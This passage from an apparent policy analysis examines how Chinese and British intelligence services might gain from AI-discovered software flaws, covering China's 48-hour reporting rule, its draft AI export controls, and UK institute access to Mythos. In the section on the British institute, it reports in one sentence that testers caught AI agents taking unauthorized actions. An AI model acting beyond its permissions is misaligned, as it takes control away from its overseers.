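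A restriction has the best chance of working before a developer publishes the weights. Congress could require hacking tests for American open-weight models, which the White House's program leaves out, and make developers withhold the weights if the results are bad. Z.ai voluntarily gave selected security partners two weeks with GLM-5.3 before publishing the weights. In the example above, two weeks would be enough for about 500 repairs. The US government can't order Z.ai to wait longer, but the Chinese government could, and it has drafted export controls on some AI technology.

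Once a model's weights are published, the government's remaining options mostly affect less determined attackers. It could make American websites take the files down, though copies would still be available elsewhere. It could also require cloud companies to look for customers who use open models to attack others. That might be more effective, because a model of this size needs several expensive chips and many criminals would have to rent them. But the cloud companies would sometimes block honest security testers by mistake, and a foreign intelligence service with its own data center would be unaffected.

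## Vulnerability reporting in China and model testing in the United Kingdom

An intelligence service can benefit from an AI model it doesn't control if someone is required to hand over the software flaws the model finds. Since 2021, China has required companies to report software flaws to the government, and the reports can reach the Ministry of State Security (MSS), the country's main civilian intelligence service. Britain has no such rule, but its agencies got access to Claude Mythos Preview through the UK AI Security Institute, a civilian body.

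### The 48-hour rule

China requires companies to report security flaws in their products to its industry ministry within 48 hours of finding them, whether or not they have a patch. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), a report for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, explains that the rule applies to every company doing business in China and seems to cover flaws in other companies' software too. In December 2021, regulators suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud because it hadn't reported a severe flaw in Log4j, open-source software that much of the world used.

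Independent researchers can't publish a flaw before a patch exists unless they coordinate with the maker and the ministry, and they can't publish code that shows how to exploit it. In practice they have to report the flaw to the maker, who then has two days to report it to the ministry. The American Vulnerabilities Equities Process, by contrast, covers only flaws the government already knows about.

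According to Cary and Del Rosso, a report can travel from the company to the MSS in four steps:

1. The company enters the flaw in the industry ministry's database.
2. The ministry shares it with the police ministry and with CNCERT/CC, the national response team for computer emergencies.
3. CNCERT/CC passes flaws from its own database to partner organizations, which are supposed to use them to protect their customers.
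4. One of those partners is the Beijing office of the MSS's 13th Bureau. Another is Beijing Topsec, a military contractor with links to the hacking of the American insurer Anthem.

The MSS also runs a separate database and expects its partner companies to submit flaws to it. A company in the top tier must employ at least 20 people who look for flaws and submit at least 35 flaws a year, five of them critical. The number of partners grew from 15 in 2016 to 151 in 2023. Cary and Del Rosso added up the minimum requirements and got 1,955 flaws a year from 1,190 researchers, but nobody outside can check how many flaws the companies actually submit.

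### Does the MSS use what it gets?

The best evidence predates the rule. In 2017 the security company Recorded Future analyzed the MSS's database and found signs that the ministry published serious flaws late, probably so that its hackers could use them first. According to Cary and Del Rosso, the MSS then deleted the historical data from the database's website. This could have an innocent explanation, but it is hard to think of one.

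The evidence since 2021 is thinner. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese hacking groups were using more zero-days and called the rule a "likely" cause, but it had less than a year of data. A public Chinese database of flaws in industrial control systems published a few hundred a year from 2018 to 2020, but only ten in 2022. A foreign company that followed the rule told Cary and Del Rosso that it got no reports back about flaws other people had found in its products. If the industry ministry were collecting flaws mainly to get them fixed, it would presumably tell the makers. But a disorganized ministry might also fail to tell them, and Cary and Del Rosso think the new system probably had bureaucratic problems.

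Other reports state the conclusion more firmly. USCC's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), from a commission that advises Congress, states that the MSS exploits flaws submitted to the government. Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline* judges that the rule, together with contests and private contractors, "likely" sustains one of the world's largest reserves of exploitable flaws. The route by which reports reach the MSS is documented, but the agency's use of them is inferred from dates and totals that don't tie a particular attack to a particular report. The inference is reasonable, because a spy service that received thousands of unpatched flaws would be unlikely to ignore them.

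The reports used to lose their value quickly. Cary and Del Rosso cite a finding that makers took nine days on average to patch a flaw in 2018 and 2019. If a company took the full 48 hours to report a flaw, the MSS had at most a week before the patch came out, plus however long its targets took to install it. AI has probably lengthened that period, since models now find flaws faster than people fix them. Each report is worth more to a spy when repairs take longer, so the rule, though unchanged, may have become much more useful to the MSS.

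### Flaws that AI models find

Cary and Del Rosso describe no exception based on how someone finds a flaw, so the rule presumably covers flaws found by AI. This is an inference from the rule's terms, and no Chinese ministry seems to have addressed the question publicly.

China's vulnerability reporting law already matters for Chinese companies. According to SecurityWeek's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm’s AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos*, 360 Digital Security Group claimed in spring 2026 that it had found 1,000 flaws with AI, including some at the Tianfu Cup, a Chinese hacking contest. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that the company called AI its "core engine of vulnerability discovery". Eugenio Benincasa, who studies Chinese hacking at ETH Zurich, thought its system was closer to Google's Big Sleep, which speeds up single stages of the work, than to Mythos. *AI vulnerability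 scanning*, a trade article on his analysis, adds that Microsoft credited one of the Windows flaws in question to researchers from Taiwan and South Korea. The figure of 1,000 may therefore be inflated, but if 360 found even a few hundred flaws, Chinese law would have required it to report them to the authorities first.

The rule may also apply to flaws that American models find. Apple and Microsoft, which both do business in China, were among the first users of Mythos Preview. Read literally, the rule would require them to tell the industry ministry within two days about any flaw that Mythos found in a product they sell in China. Whether they did so isn't public, and their lawyers may read the rule more narrowly. If they did report such flaws, the MSS could have received part of the output of a model that Anthropic doesn't offer in China. An American agency that wanted to warn such a company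 about a flaw would also have to worry that the MSS might learn of it.

### China's draft export controls

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026), a Chinese news agency article, reports that two of them concern hacking. The draft would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and would require a license to export technology that uses AI to help find vulnerabilities. The commerce ministry said the malicious-code technology could be used to attack critical infrastructure, defense and government systems, and could do harm if "non-state actors" or malicious organizations got hold of it. The controls apply only to exports, so they don't limit what China's own agencies may do with such tools.

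General-purpose models have their own thresholds, and *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026) lists three. A model's core technology would become a restricted export if the model used at least 10²⁶ computing operations, had at least two trillion parameters, or ranked among the world's top ten. Models trained on certain sensitive data would face controls regardless of size, and *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of the most sensitive of these.

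None of the three thresholds measures hacking ability. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is skilled at hacking but has less than a sixth of the parameters that the size threshold requires. It would be restricted only because of its ranking or the computing it used, or if officials treated it as a hacking tool. Z.ai said that the model's hacking ability grew faster than expected late in training, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). A developer might therefore not know until the end of training whether it had built a model the government wants to control.

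The draft exempts technology that is already public, including the published versions of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. 谢 and 黄 report that the ministry plans automatic licenses for new open-source releases of AI technology, which would let a developer export almost as soon as it files. Because the developer would still have to file, the ministry would get early notice and could later start refusing licenses.

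It is less clear whether the ban covers the weights of a general model that is also very good at writing malicious code. If officials decide that it does, an automatic license wouldn't help, because licenses are only for restricted technology. Officials could then block the next GLM's public release, though the ministry's declared support for open source suggests they wouldn't.

China also defines exports differently from the US Commerce Department, which in June counted remote use of Fable 5 as an export. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the Chinese draft covers installing a restricted model overseas but not using it through a programming interface. A foreign customer could keep sending questions to a model in China, where the Chinese developer can see them.

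荣 traces the draft largely to Manus, an AI company that moved from China to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion, until Beijing blocked the deal in April. Hacking was probably not the main reason for the draft. Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026) noted that officials were consulting Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, in July. The options then ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside the country, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. The ministries chose something close to light registration for open models.

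Public comments closed on November 15. Until a final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register before exporting, partly so the commerce ministry can learn how much demand there is, according to 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026).

The commerce ministry would run this system, and the published explanations give the MSS no role in it. The MSS could presumably still ask a developer privately for an unreleased model without any export rule, because a 2017 law obliges Chinese organizations to support state intelligence work. There is no public evidence that it has done so.

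### The British institute and GCHQ

In Britain, the AI Security Institute and GCHQ answer to different ministers. Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* explains that the institute got early access to Mythos Preview because the government wanted to check Anthropic's claims. The institute published its results in April.

The separation between the AI Security Institute and GCHQ isn't complete. In its report on Mythos, the institute calls the staff of the National Cyber Security Centre, GCHQ's defensive arm, "our colleagues". According to the UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab*, the center and the science department jointly run a unit that tries out frontier models in defending government networks. Cooperation on defense is therefore documented, but there is no documentation of whether the institute gives GCHQ results that it doesn't publish, although it would be surprising if it refused.

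The evidence that GCHQ can use Mythos is one sentence in an April Axios story about the NSA. Axios wrote that the NSA's British counterparts "have said they have access to the model" through the institute. It didn't name GCHQ, which is the NSA's counterpart, and the statement might have come from GCHQ's defensive arm alone. GCHQ staff could have their own accounts, or they could ask the institute to run things for them. The access is more likely to be for defense than offense because it came through a civilian tester, but that is also an inference.

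Officials were also negotiating that month to give British companies, especially in finance, supervised access to Mythos through the institute, according to Crowdfund Insider's *UK Government in Discussions with Anthropic for Limited Access to Claude Mythos* (2026). The institute was starting to arrange British access to American models as well as test them.

The institute depends on developers being willing to share their models. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on September 1 without first giving it to the institute to test, though it had given it to similar American organizations. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, drawing on the Financial Times, reported that this was a first for an Anthropic model and raised fears of protectionism among American developers. Anthropic gave no public explanation, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic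 skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The institute's testers had caught Anthropic and OpenAI agents taking unauthorized actions in August, but no public evidence links this to the decision.

If GCHQ's access depends on the institute's, either Anthropic or the US government can end both at once. The June export-control letter covered all foreigners worldwide, with no published exception for allied intelligence officers. GCHQ may have another source of access, perhaps through the NSA, its closest partner, but nobody has reported one.

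### The Five Eyes warning

On June 22, 2026, the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, jointly warned that they expected frontier models to transform both attack and defense. NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) says, "The timeline is not years, it is months." Five of the six officials who signed it work for signals-intelligence agencies or their defensive arms, and the sixth ran CISA, the American civilian agency.

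They addressed business leaders and gave mostly familiar advice: disconnect systems that don't need to be online, install patches faster, replace unsupported systems, limit who has access, and rehearse for a break-in. They didn't ask for control over any model or propose limits on who may use one. They also urged organizations to use AI for defense. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had been offline for ten days by then on the orders of one of the five governments, so defenders who took this advice had to use other AI systems.

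The warning is decent evidence that the agencies' defensive sides took AI hacking seriously, but we can infer little from it about what the offensive sides wanted, because they were unlikely to disclose that in a press release.

### What each service gets

| | Ministry of State Security | GCHQ |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws | Documented route for compulsory reports; use in attacks inferred | What it finds or receives voluntarily |
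| Test results | No public evidence | The institute's published results; unpublished ones inferred |
| Models | Any open-weight model; access to unreleased Chinese models inferred from the 2017 law | Mythos Preview through the institute, on Axios' account |
| Say over release | None documented; the commerce ministry would license some exports | None documented; the institute tests by consent |

China has something like degree 3 on the scale of control, in which the agency sees significant findings first. This is compulsory for companies that make and use software, but not for companies that make models. GCHQ is at degree 1 as a user and gets some of the benefit of degree 2 through the institute.

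Better models help the two services unequally. When a model finds more flaws, companies doing business in China have more to report, no matter where the model runs. A better American model benefits GCHQ only if the agency can use it, and in September even the institute couldn't count on having access to one before release.

Britain could copy China's 48-hour rule, but Cary and Del Rosso argued in 2023 that copying it would not help the United States defend itself, because knowing about a flaw doesn't enable a government to protect private networks, and a central store of information about flaws would attract foreign spies. Their argument applies about as well to Britain. It doesn't consider how useful the flaws would be for attack, which is presumably why a spy agency would want the rule.
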